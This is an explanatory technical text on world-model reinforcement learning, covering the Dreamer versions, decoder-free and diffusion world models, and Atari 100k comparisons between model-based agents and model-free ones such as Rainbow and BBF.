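The critic needs a target to learn from, and an imagined rollout offers several. One could take the first predicted reward and add the critic's estimate for the next state. This relies heavily on the critic, which is poor at first. One could also add up all 15 rewards and use the critic only at the end, but that sum varies a lot with the random draws along the way, and it contains every error the world model makes. The lambda-return is a weighted average of these targets and all those in between. The easiest way to compute it is backwards from the last step, H. In the step numbering that Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, use for a variant of Dreamer, it reads

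Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γcₜ₊₁ · [ (1 − λ) · v(sₜ₊₁) + λ · Rₜ₊₁ ], with R at the last step equal to v(s) there

Here v is the critic's estimate, s is the state (h and z together), and c is the predicted probability that the episode continues. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and Dreamer sets it to 0.95. The return uses only the next reward and the critic's estimate when λ is 0, and uses the critic only at the end of the rollout when λ is 1.

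Take a rollout of three steps in Pong, in which the agent wins a point on the third. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the game goes on throughout (c = 1), and γ is 0.99, as in the first Dreamer. Suppose the critic gives 0.5 for the first imagined state, 0.6 for the second and 0.2 for the third, where a new rally is about to begin. Then

- R₃ = v(s₃) = 0.2
- R₂ = 1 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 1.198
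- R₁ = 0 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 1.198) = 1.156
- R₀ = 0 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1.156) = 1.112

The same number, 1.112, is also a weighted average of three targets. Looking one step ahead gives 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, looking two steps ahead gives 0.588, and using the whole rollout gives 1.174. Their weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025. If the critic's estimate for the starting state was 0.4, training moves it up towards 1.112. If the point had been the agent's twenty-first, the game would have ended, c₃ would be close to 0, and R₂ would be just 1.

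In a 15-step rollout, the longest target has a weight of 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, and the shorter ones make up the rest. The critic still matters a great deal, because rewards that arrive after the rollout ends can affect the actor only through it. In the third Dreamer, γ is 0.997, so a reward 15 steps away keeps 96 per cent of its value.

In *Dream to Control*, Hafner and colleagues tested how much this helps by training an actor on the imagined rewards alone, without a critic. The actor was short-sighted. It could handle tasks such as walking, where good reactions are enough, but not ones such as the acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to build up swing before it receives any reward. With the critic, results depended much less on rollout length and were good even when the rollouts were short.

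### Version 1: following the gradient through the model

The actor also learns from these returns. Neural networks calculate every step of an imagined rollout, and the return depends on the predicted rewards and values, which depend on the states, which in turn depend on the actions. The first Dreamer can therefore work backwards through the whole chain to calculate how a slight change in the first action would alter the return 15 steps later, which it couldn't do in a real environment. It then changes the actor's parameters in the direction that raises the return.

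Random draws would normally break the chain, and Dreamer avoids this with a standard device called reparameterisation. It computes the action as

a = tanh(μ + σε)

where the actor supplies the centre μ and the spread σ, and ε is a random number from a fixed bell curve. Once ε is drawn, the action varies smoothly with μ and σ. The Gaussian latent variables work in the same way.

On 20 control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million simulator steps. D4PG reached 786 after 100 million, and PlaNet scored 332. The comparison with PlaNet probably overstates Dreamer's advantage somewhat, because Hafner and colleagues ran PlaNet with each action repeated twice, whereas the original PlaNet repeated actions up to eight times, depending on the task. With fewer repeats, a plan of 12 actions covers less time, which hurts PlaNet because it doesn't account for anything after the twelfth action.

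### Version 2: codes made of categories

DreamerV2, the 2020 version, was built for Atari, where two parts of the first design worked badly. Hafner and colleagues replaced one of them, the bell-curve latent variable, with 32 categorical variables that each take one of 32 values. A state's code is therefore a list of 1,024 zeros and ones, with exactly 32 ones. The program ignores the random draw when it computes gradients, much as SimPLe ignores the rounding of its bits.

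The other was the gradient through the dynamics. A joystick move is either up or down, and there is no slightly higher "up" whose effect one could calculate. Ignoring the draw again gives an approximate gradient, but a biased one. The second version therefore trains its Atari actor with Reinforce, a much older rule that needs no gradient through the model. It makes an action more likely in proportion to

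Rₜ − v(sₜ)

the amount by which the return beat the critic's estimate. In the Pong example this is 1.112 − 0.4 = 0.712, so the first action becomes more likely. The drawback is noise, because a bad action followed by good luck gets the same credit as a good one. Imagined rollouts are cheap enough to average much of this out. When the team used only gradients through the model, scores fell on 44 of 55 games and rose on 5. For continuous control the opposite held, and there they kept the gradients of version 1.

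A third change concerned the KL term, which training can reduce either by improving the dynamics predictor or, in the Kung Fu Master example, by making the encoder's output less definite about which side the opponent is on. Early in training the dynamics predictor is poor, so pulling the encoder's output towards its predictions destroys useful information. "KL balancing" splits the term in two, so that 80 per cent of the adjustment goes to the dynamics predictor and 20 per cent to the encoder. This change raised scores on 44 of the 55 games and lowered them on 6. Removing it cut the median human-normalised score from 1.64 to 0.84, while going back to Gaussian latent variables cut it to 1.08. These tests used only two training runs per game, but differences of this size across so many games are unlikely to be luck.

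After 200 million frames of play per game, the full agent reached a median score of 2.15, compared with 1.47 for Rainbow. Training took under ten days on one graphics processor and used 468 billion imagined states, more than 9,000 for every real observation.

### Version 3: one setting for every task

DreamerV2 still needed tuning. The KL weight β was 0.1 for Atari, 1 for most control tasks and 2 for a simulated humanoid. For a new task, Hafner and colleagues recommended searching over four KL weights, four levels of exploration and two discount factors. Each run on an Atari game took ten days, so trying all 32 combinations on one game would take 320 days on a single processor.

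DreamerV3, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025, uses a single configuration for all tasks. Most of its changes deal with quantities whose size varies across tasks.

**Large and small numbers.** A reward may be 0.01 in one task and 10,000 in another. DreamerV2 squashed all rewards into the range from −1 to 1 with a smooth curve, which hides the difference between large rewards much as SimPLe's clipping does. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

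symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 10 into 2.4 and 500 into 6.2, and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. Unlike an ordinary logarithm, it also works for negative numbers. The agent applies it to inputs that are lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles, rather than images.

Rewards and returns are also uncertain. If a shot earns either 0 or 100, a network trained to output one number settles near the average, and a large error produces a large adjustment that may destabilise training. DreamerV3 instead uses **two-hot regression**, in which the reward predictor and critic give probabilities for a fixed set of values, or bins. The bins are close together near zero and far apart further out. A target between two bins is split between them. With bins at 5 and 15, a target of 7 becomes a weight of 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7. The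 network learns to match these weights, and the size of the adjustment no longer depends on the size of the reward. The final prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

**Free bits.** The right KL weight depended on the pictures. Three-dimensional scenes are full of irrelevant detail, which calls for a strong KL term to simplify the code. Where single pixels matter, as in many Atari games, a strong term erases them. DreamerV3 gives the encoder's half of the term a weight of only 0.1, against 1 for the dynamics predictor's half, and stops reducing either half once it is below 1 nat:

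max(1, KL)

If the model can't predict only which side the opponent enters from, that uncertainty is 0.69 nats, which is below the threshold, so the encoder can record the side without penalty. The threshold also blocks a useless solution in which the code contains nothing and is therefore perfectly predictable. PlaNet and the first Dreamer already had a threshold of 3 nats. DreamerV2 replaced it with KL balancing, and DreamerV3 uses both.

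**Return normalisation.** The actor gets a small bonus for entropy, or variety in its choice of actions, so that it keeps exploring. A fixed bonus would have too little effect when returns are in the thousands and too much when they are tiny. DreamerV3 therefore divides Rₜ − v(sₜ) by S, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. If S is 5,000, an action that does 500 points better than expected counts as 0.1. Using percentiles prevents a few unusual episodes from setting the scale. If S is below 1, DreamerV3 divides by 1 instead. When the agent has found almost no reward, the differences between returns are mostly noise, and magnifying them would outweigh the bonus when exploration matters most.

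Dreamer also has smaller safeguards. The reward predictor and the critic start with outputs of exactly zero, because random starting values can produce large imaginary rewards that delay learning. The critic also trains on recorded rewards, with a lower weight, which helps when the reward is hard to predict. The actor now learns by Reinforce in every task, including those with continuous actions, and no longer uses the gradient through the dynamics that distinguished the first version.

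Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. The treatment of the KL term mattered most, followed by return normalisation and two-hot regression. Each was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, as one would expect, since they were meant to make a single configuration work on every task. The agent ran with the same settings on more than 150 tasks and was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds from recordings alone.

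### Dreamer beside SimPLe

Both agents follow the same basic loop, start each rollout from real experience, and use a value estimate where the rollout stops. They differ in what happens during the rollout.

| | SimPLe | Dreamer (version 3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rolls forward | Whole frames of 105 by 80 pixels | A memory and a categorical code |
| Information about the past | The last four frames | A recurrent memory |
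| Rollout length | 50 steps, about 3 seconds of Atari | 15 steps, about 1 second |
| Imagined steps per real one on Atari 100k | 148 | About 1,900 |
| Pixels in imagined practice | In and out at every step | None |
| What the policy receives in real play | Frames | The encoder's code and the memory |

The figure of 1,900 follows from the published settings. On Atari 100k, DreamerV3 replays each real step 128 times on average, and if every replayed state starts a 15-step rollout, as in version 2, that makes 128 × 15 = 1,920 imagined steps. Over the whole benchmark this comes to 192 million steps per game, almost 13 times SimPLe's 15.2 million. By the estimates in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Dreamer still needs only about a fiftieth of SimPLe's time on the same processor. Its total training time per imagined step is therefore about 600 times shorter. This Dreamer is faster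 per step, despite having 200 million parameters to SimPLe's 74 million, because its image-processing layers don't run during imagination.

Part of the saving comes from drawing the random code in one step. Dreamer samples all its categorical variables at once, independently of each other given the memory, whereas SimPLe generates its bits one after another, each depending on the ones before. Dreamer's method is faster, but it could produce combinations that don't belong together, such as an opponent on the left in the pose of one on the right. According to Hafner and colleagues, the encoder's half of the KL term makes independent sampling possible by pushing the encoder towards codes that the simpler predictor can predict.

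Dreamer still uses pixels in two places. The encoder processes every real frame, both in training and in play, and the decoder redraws the recorded frames while the world model trains. Most of the information in the state is there because it helped the decoder redraw frames. Researchers dispute whether an agent needs to learn by redrawing, and Burchi and Timofte's MuDreamer works without it.

The design also has a drawback. Dreamer's actor receives only the world model's description of the screen, so if the encoder leaves out a small object, the actor can't respond to it, even in the real game. SimPLe's policy receives the real screen during real play, so a bullet that the world model failed to predict is still in its input. Some evidence suggests that better descriptions would help Dreamer. In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) took trained DreamerV3 agents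 and refined their internal state before each action, so that the futures imagined from it became less uncertain. The agents navigated three-dimensional environments better, even though none of their networks had changed.

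## Does the model have to predict pixels?

Dreamer's world model learns what to record mostly by redrawing frames, and the loss for this gives small objects very little weight.

Pong's ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 high on a screen of 160 by 210, so it covers 0.024 per cent of the screen. Many agents shrink the frame to 64 by 64, which reduces the ball to the area of about one pixel out of 4,096. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ball is 0.5 brighter than the background. A decoder that omits only the ball has a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. A decoder that draws the ball correctly but gets every other pixel wrong by 0.0078, about two of the 256 grey levels, has a squared error of 4,095 × 0.0078², which is also about 0.25. The two decoders get the same loss, even though the first one's picture is useless for playing and the second one's looks perfect.

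Models trained on pixel error can still learn Pong. In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, the agent IRIS exactly predicts the ball, the paddles and the scoreboard after 120 games of training. Pong's background never changes, so a network soon learns to draw it almost perfectly, and most of the remaining error comes from things that move. A model is much more likely to miss the ball when the rest of the scene keeps changing too.

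Burchi and Timofte tested such scenes by replacing the plain backgrounds of 20 simulated control tasks with driving videos. DreamerV3's mean score was 84, compared with a published 740 on the plain versions and 48 for random actions. On the task of catching a ball in a cup, its score fell from 957 to 28, slightly below random. The decoder reconstructed the passing scenery but left out the robot's body.

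Researchers have tried to solve this by generating better images, by compressing frames into tokens or short codes, by predicting codes without a decoder, and by predicting only reward, value and policy.

### Drawing better pictures

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, argue that compression is the problem. A distant pedestrian takes up few pixels but should change what a driver does, and a model that squeezes each frame into a short code may lose the pedestrian. Their agent, DIAMOND, predicts whole frames with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training repeats three steps:

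1. Take a real frame from the replay buffer and add random noise, anywhere from faint to overwhelming.
2. Give the network the noisy frame, the few frames before it and the agent's actions, and have it estimate the clean frame.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error between its estimate and the real frame.

To generate each imagined frame, DIAMOND starts from pure noise and removes the noise in three passes. It adds the new frame to the recent ones, and the policy chooses its next action based on these frames. A separate network predicts the reward and whether the game has ended.

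The loss is still a squared error over pixels, so small objects get no extra weight. Part of the benefit comes from removing noise in several passes. A single pass gives the same blur as a deterministic predictor when several next frames are possible. Alonso and colleagues saw this in Boxing, where one pass blurred the opponent but drew the agent's own boxer sharply, because the model was given the agent's action. With more passes, the partly denoised picture is already closer to one outcome, and the next pass sharpens that one.

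### Tokens and short codes

IRIS compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 16 tokens from a learned vocabulary of 512. Each token takes 9 bits, so a frame takes 144 bits, compared with 98,304 for the raw colour image. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time from earlier tokens and actions. It also predicts the reward and whether the game ends. A decoder turns the tokens back into a picture, which the policy takes as input.

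This approach uses transformers for something they already do well, continuing sequences of discrete symbols. Because IRIS samples the tokens, it can continue one frame in several ways. From a Kung Fu Master frame that shows only the player, it generated different numbers and types of opponents.

Sixteen tokens per frame can be too few. In Alien, the compressed frames often left out the player or put rewards in the wrong place, and 64 tokens fixed this. The extra tokens raised the score from 854 to 1,890 in Asterix and from 53 to 283 in Bank Heist, but only from 420 to 570 in Alien, so accurate frames evidently don't make that game easy to learn. More tokens also require more computation. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) describes a successor that instead uses "Δ-tokens", which encode what is new in a frame given the frames and actions before it.

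To compare the two kinds of model, Alonso and colleagues trained the DIAMOND and IRIS world models on the same 100,000 frames of expert play per game. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward and back from one frame to the next, and in Breakout the bricks and the score changed without cause. DIAMOND's frames stayed consistent, even though it needs only 3 network passes per frame, compared with 16 for IRIS. The full DIAMOND agent scored 3,699 in Asterix and 133 in Breakout, compared with 854 and 84 for IRIS. The two agents learn to act in similar ways, so the team attributes DIAMOND's higher scores to its world model.

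Visual detail doesn't explain the scores in every game, however. IRIS gained a lot from extra tokens in Bank Heist, yet DIAMOND scored 20 there, barely above random play (14), while DreamerV3 scored 649. In Battle Zone, IRIS beat DIAMOND by 13,074 to 4,702.

Other agents use transformers but, like Dreamer, don't generate frames during imagination. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) describes TWM, which encodes each observation as a code of 32 categorical variables, the same format as DreamerV2's. A transformer predicts the next code from past codes, actions and rewards, and the policy trains on the codes. The transformer can use any recent step directly, whereas Dreamer's recurrent network must compress the past into one state. Robine and colleagues suggest that this also makes it easier to ignore a bad prediction. TWM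 doesn't need the transformer in real play, because its policy acts on a code made from the last four frames.

STORM adapts DreamerV3 in a similar way but divides the input into tokens differently. TWISTER, from 2025, adds contrastive learning, in which the model has to pick the true future out of a set of alternatives. Simulus, also from 2025, extends the token approach to inputs other than images, such as a robot's joint angles.

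A transformer changes how the model uses past frames, but not what the code contains. IRIS and TWM both learn their codes by reconstructing frames, so a small object can still be left out.

### Dropping the decoder

A model can learn to predict the next frame's embedding, the list of numbers that an encoder computes from an image, rather than its pixels. However, the encoder can reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same list, which contains no information about the image. This failure is called representation collapse. Training a decoder to reconstruct the frames prevents it, because no network can reconstruct different frames from the same list.

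Burchi and Timofte's MuDreamer makes other predictions instead of redrawing the image. It uses its state to predict the reward, the end of the episode and the value. It also uses the previous state and the new image to predict which action the agent took between them. Predicting the action requires the encoder to capture what the agent moves, which helps when rewards are rare.

On some tasks, the features still shrank towards a constant despite these predictions. Burchi and Timofte prevented this with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a fixed spread across a batch of training images. This amplifies small differences between images that would otherwise disappear. On the 20 control tasks with plain backgrounds, MuDreamer averaged 785, compared with 690 without batch normalisation and 505 without the value and action predictors.

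Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, use a loss that penalises collapse directly. Their model converts its state into a list of numbers as long as the image's embedding, and compares the two lists over a batch of frames:

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the i-th number of one list and the j-th number of the other, and α is a weight. Take lists of just two numbers in Pong:

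- If both lists give the ball's height first and its horizontal position second, and the two are unrelated, then C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and the other correlations are 0. The loss is 0.
- If both numbers in each list give the height, all four correlations are 1 and the loss is 2α. The second term penalises this repetition.
- If the numbers never change, all correlations are 0 and the loss is 2.

Earlier decoder-free agents such as DreamerPro avoided collapse by training on randomly shifted copies of each image, which can distort or cut off small objects. When Morihira and colleagues removed the shifts, DreamerPro did almost as badly as a Dreamer whose decoder had been removed and not replaced.

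Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, stay closest to plain prediction. Their model uses its memory to predict the embedding û of the next frame, and the loss is

−cos(u, û)

where u is the embedding that the encoder actually computes. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This loss moves only the prediction towards the embedding, never the embedding towards the prediction, which closes the most direct route to collapse. The predictors also learn at a higher rate than the encoder, so they can keep up as the embeddings change. Hauri and Zenke base this choice on theoretical work about when self-prediction remains stable.

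### Only reward, value and policy

MuZero encodes the screen or board as a state, and a network predicts how each hypothetical action would change that state. From each predicted state, it estimates the reward, the value and a policy. The predicted state doesn't have to match the next screen or even an embedding of it.

During training, MuZero follows a recorded sequence of actions for several steps inside the model. It compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones, and the predicted values with estimates of the return. The policy targets come from a tree search, which tries promising sequences of actions in the model and counts how often it chose each first action. These counts usually make a better policy than the network's own output, so the network is trained to match them.

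The best argument for this design is that the state only has to include what affects decisions. The ball in Pong covers few pixels, but it determines who wins the point, so a model that leaves it out will predict values badly. Burchi and Timofte note that MuZero reached superhuman performance in chess, shogi and Go. It is harder to apply to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, because the search first has to divide them into a limited set of choices.

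MuZero also lacks the dense training signal that pixels provide and learns from only a few numbers per step. EfficientZero, a later version, adds a loss that trains each predicted state to match the one encoded from the real next frame. EfficientZero's mean human-normalised score on Atari 100k was 1.94, compared with 0.56 for MuZero, although it also included two other changes.

### What DreamerV3's ablation settled

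*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* tests which training signals DreamerV3 needs. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues trained one version in which errors in predicting reward and value did not shape the world model's state, and another in which errors in reconstructing the image did not. They report that performance depended mostly on image reconstruction, whereas most earlier agents relied on reward and value.

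This is weaker evidence for predicting pixels than it looks, because blocking the decoder's signal removes both the pixels and the only detailed signal that doesn't depend on reward. Hauri and Zenke's experiments help to separate the two. They used a million steps of play in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft.

| Agent | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with decoder | 14.5 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 |
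| Dreamer-CDP, reward errors don't shape the state | 12.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL terms | 6.3 |
| Dreamer-CDP without embedding prediction | 3.2 |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 |

The version without embedding prediction is DreamerV3 without its decoder's signal, and its score of 3.2 agrees with the earlier ablation. Predicting embeddings recovers all of the lost performance. The state therefore needs a rich training signal besides reward, but at least in Crafter, that signal doesn't have to come from predicting pixels. MuDreamer's low score shows that not every substitute works. Hauri and Zenke think this is because actions reveal too little in this game.

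Dreamer-CDP matches DreamerV3 less closely than it appears from the table. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, and DreamerV3 earned more total reward, 11.7 to Dreamer-CDP's 9.8. One possible reason is that Dreamer-CDP reaches more of the rare achievements but is less reliable at the common ones. The figures for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro also come from earlier papers, not from runs alongside Dreamer-CDP.

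### An encoder that can run backwards

Another design from 2026 gets round the choice between pixels and embeddings. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, use an encoder that is exactly invertible, so every code corresponds to one image and the program can recover the image by running the encoder in reverse. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next code z, which also gives an exact probability for the next image. Training minimises

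−ln p(z) − ln |det J|

where J, the Jacobian, describes how the encoder stretches or shrinks small differences between images. The second term prevents collapse. Suppose the encoder halves all d numbers in every code. The codes now lie closer together and are easier to predict, which lowers the first term by d · ln 2. But the second term rises by exactly d · ln 2, so the encoder gains nothing.

The model trains on the probability of whole images but plans without generating any. In Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, it passed 100 pipes in all ten test games. Two comparison models that predicted embeddings never passed more than one pipe. In Boxing, a policy trained on the model's predictions scored 77, compared with 64 for DreamerV3, though Li and colleagues had limited DreamerV3's memory to three frames.

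A code can keep all the information in an image without separating out the parts that matter for planning. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position, the planner picks the actions whose predicted code is closest to the code of a goal image. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time when the model also learned to infer actions from pairs of codes, much as MuDreamer does, but only 34 per cent of the time when the model didn't. The codes are also as large as the images, which makes planning slow. Each decision in Push-T took 10 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for LeWM, a compact model that predicts embeddings and did about as well on that task.

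### Which tasks favour which target

The clearest evidence against reconstructing pixels comes from tasks with moving backgrounds. With driving videos in the background, MuDreamer, which doesn't reconstruct pixels, averaged 517, compared with 84 for DreamerV3. In the ball-and-cup task it scored 905, almost as high as with a plain background. It still failed completely at some tasks, including one with a one-legged hopper.

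R2-Dreamer handles small objects well, at least in its developers' own test. Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects in five control tasks, for example reducing the ball in the ball-and-cup task to a twelfth of its size. R2-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3 and the decoder-free agents that train on shifted images, and adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer made it much worse. On standard tasks it roughly matched DreamerV3. They have not tested it with moving backgrounds, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would have an advantage there.

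Reconstructing the image remains a good choice when the background is plain and rewards are rare. In a version of the cart-and-pole task that gives a reward only when the pole is nearly upright, DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, scored 793, and MuDreamer, which does not, scored 582. When driving videos replaced the plain background, both scored almost zero.

Speed is a minor consideration in deciding whether Dreamer-style agents should predict pixels, since they don't generate frames during imagined rollouts. R2-Dreamer took 4.4 hours for a million steps of a walking task, while DreamerV3 took 7.0 hours in the same codebase and 6.6 hours in Hafner's faster implementation.

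A developer can also see what a model predicts without training the model to predict pixels. Burchi and Timofte added a decoder to MuDreamer without letting the decoder's errors affect the rest of the network. The decoder redrew scenes with plain backgrounds well, so the model's state contained the information needed to draw them, even though the state had not been trained for redrawing.

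## Does it need less experience than model-free learning?

Agents with world models clearly need less real play than the standard model-free agents of the late 2010s. But researchers had tuned those agents for much more data, and when others retuned them for two hours of play per game, SimPLe's advantage mostly disappeared. Since then, the lead on Atari 100k has alternated between agents with world models and agents without them.

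### SimPLe against Rainbow

For each of the 26 games, Kaiser and colleagues took SimPLe's average score after 100,000 interactions and counted how many interactions Rainbow needed to reach it. Rainbow needed at least twice as many in more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many in Freeway. The advantage over PPO was even larger, and in some games PPO needed 10 million interactions to match SimPLe's score.

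Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow extensively, but for its performance at a million interactions, ten times the amount in the test. Van Hasselt and colleagues suspected that Rainbow could do much better with settings chosen for little data. Their version updated its network after every interaction instead of every fourth, started learning after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000, and added up 20 real rewards instead of 3 before relying on its value estimate. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25 per cent ahead at 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games, although this count uses the scores from SimPLe's first preprint, which Kaiser and colleagues later improved.

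In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kacper Kielak went further, giving Rainbow eight updates per interaction, 32 times the usual rate. This agent and the improved SimPLe each scored higher than the other in 13 games. In the final version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues accept the result and report the same 13–13 count for both retuned Rainbows.

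The two agents won different kinds of games. SimPLe scored far higher than Kielak's Rainbow in Pong (12.8 against 1.3) and Crazy Climber (62,584 against 21,328). Rainbow led by a wide margin in Hero (6,459 against 2,657) and Demon Attack (712 against 208). It also won Freeway, the game in which SimPLe had originally looked best, by 25 to 16.7.

Kielak concludes that SimPLe owed its efficiency to the number of updates and not to its world model. The results show that an agent can reach SimPLe's overall level without a world model, but not that the model contributed nothing. Kielak found that eight updates per interaction worked best for Rainbow, whereas SimPLe's policy made use of almost four times as many. Predicted video may be harder to over-fit than a small buffer of recordings, because it keeps supplying new situations. Later model-free agents got past Rainbow's limit of eight updates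 by periodically resetting parts of their networks.

### What a model can add to a replay buffer

Van Hasselt and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect Rainbow to do well. A replay buffer is already a kind of model. Given a stored situation and the action the agent took there, it returns the reward and the next situation that actually followed. If a learned model of Pong reproduced every stored transition perfectly, and the agent used it only for those situations and actions, training on the model would be identical to training on the buffer. A model with errors, used in the same way, should do no better.

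A learned model should therefore help only if the agent uses it for something the buffer can't do. The paper proposes two such uses.

- **Choosing the next action.** A model can compare several moves from the situation now on the screen, which is usually not in the buffer. Its errors also do less harm here, because acting on them exposes them, as with the blocked path in Sutton's maze.
- **Working backwards.** A model can also predict which earlier situation and action might have led to a real situation, and the agent can then update the value of the earlier one. If the prediction is wrong, the agent has changed the value of a situation that may never occur. A wrong forward prediction spoils the value of a real one.

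The team tested both ideas in a small maze of four rooms. Planning further ahead from the current position reduced the number of steps the agent needed. Training on backward predictions was faster than training on forward ones, whether or not the maze sometimes moved the agent at random. Without these random moves, though, plain replay did about as well as the backward model early on and slightly better later.

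SimPLe doesn't quite fit the argument. Its policy tries new actions inside the model and follows the consequences for 50 steps, so it gets simulated experience that the buffer lacks. The 13–13 result suggests that, for SimPLe, this benefit and the harm from the model's prediction errors roughly balanced. Later results gave more support to the argument about choosing actions. EfficientZero and its successor, which search ahead in a learned model before each move, achieved some of the best results on Atari 100k.

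### The advantage shrinks with more data

Kaiser and colleagues also trained SimPLe with other amounts of play. The results were poor with 20,000 interactions, but almost as good with 50,000 as with 100,000. They kept improving up to 500,000, by which point PPO had caught up. SimPLe therefore had an advantage over PPO only when there was enough data to train a useful model but too little for PPO to learn well without one.

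A policy trained by SimPLe was also a useful starting point for further training with PPO, but the final scores were lower. Kaiser and colleagues think this was because SimPLe's policy had almost stopped varying its actions by 100,000 interactions, so it explored too little afterwards.

Model-free agents built for small amounts of data can level off too. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) trained the model-free agent SPR and its successor SR-SPR for a million interactions on 55 Atari games. Both stagnated, and SR-SPR had lost its lead over SPR by the end. Their own model-free agent, BBF, kept improving. A plateau may therefore come more from settings chosen for a short run than from using a world model.

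### Atari 100k since 2019

The table below gives human-normalised scores, where 1 is the human reference. Schwarzer and colleagues calculated the figures for six of the agents, including the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores. The scores for SimPLe, TWM and DreamerV3 come from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and those for EfficientZero V2 come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

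| Agent | Year | Use of a world model | Mean | Median | IQM | Network and computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Imagination training | 0.33 | 0.13 | – | 5 GPU-days per game |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 2019 | None | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Small network, 1 update per step |
| SPR | 2020 | None | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Small network, 0.1 GPU-days |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Tree search | 1.95 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.6 GPU-days or more |
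| IRIS | 2022 | Imagination training | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 3.5 GPU-days |
| TWM | 2023 | Imagination training | 0.96 | 0.51 | – | 0.4 GPU-days |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Imagination training | 1.25 | 0.49 | – | 200 million parameters, 0.1 GPU-days |
| SR-SPR | 2023 | None | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.63 | Small network, up to 16 updates per step |
| BBF | 2023 | None | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | Large network, 8 updates per step, 0.2 GPU-days |
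| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Tree search | 2.43 | 1.29 | – | Smaller network and fewer updates than BBF |

A GPU-day is one day on one A100 processor. These comparisons leave out DIAMOND, the diffusion agent of Alonso and colleagues. Its mean score of 1.46 in 2024 was the best until then for an agent trained entirely inside a world model.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human reference on both mean and median score after two hours of play. It beat the human reference in 14 of the 26 games. DQN has a similar mean (2.20) and a lower median (0.96) on the same games, but only after 500 times as much play.

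Two years later BBF reached about the same level without planning or imagined practice. It started from SR-SPR. Murphy, in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, ranks BBF's larger network as the most important change, followed by the number of updates. But when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged SR-SPR's network without making other changes, its performance collapsed. BBF needed stronger resets and other measures against over-fitting before it could benefit from a network with 15 layers, each four times the usual width.

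BBF is model-free in the usual sense, but like SPR, it trains its network to predict the network's own internal description of future frames. It uses these predictions only to learn better features, never to plan or practise. Removing this prediction objective made BBF much worse, and EfficientZero uses an almost identical one. BBF's success is therefore evidence that an agent can do without imagined experience, but not that it can do without learning to predict.

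Researchers were still building on these agents in 2026. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) builds on BBF, and *JEDI* (2026) builds on DIAMOND. Newer agents do not always score higher, often because they have other aims. The Q-learning agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 17 in Breakout and 4,880 in Battle Zone, compared with 371 and 24,460 for BBF and 10 and 20,300 for DreamerV3.

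### Three averages, three rankings

BBF scores higher than EfficientZero on the mean and the IQM but lower on the median. The contrast is even sharper for IRIS and SPR, since IRIS has a much higher mean (1.05 against 0.62) but a lower median (0.29 against 0.40).

As with SimPLe, a few very high scores raise BBF's mean. Its normalised score in Breakout is 12.8, which adds 0.49 to the mean. Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull account for more than half of its total normalised score over the 26 games.

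The median has the opposite problem, because it leaves out most of the scores. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th best results. BBF beat the human reference in 12 games, so both of those results are just below 1, at 0.97 in Bank Heist and 0.86 in Freeway. EfficientZero beat it in 14, so its median is above 1. Either agent could score zero in its 12 worst games without changing its median.

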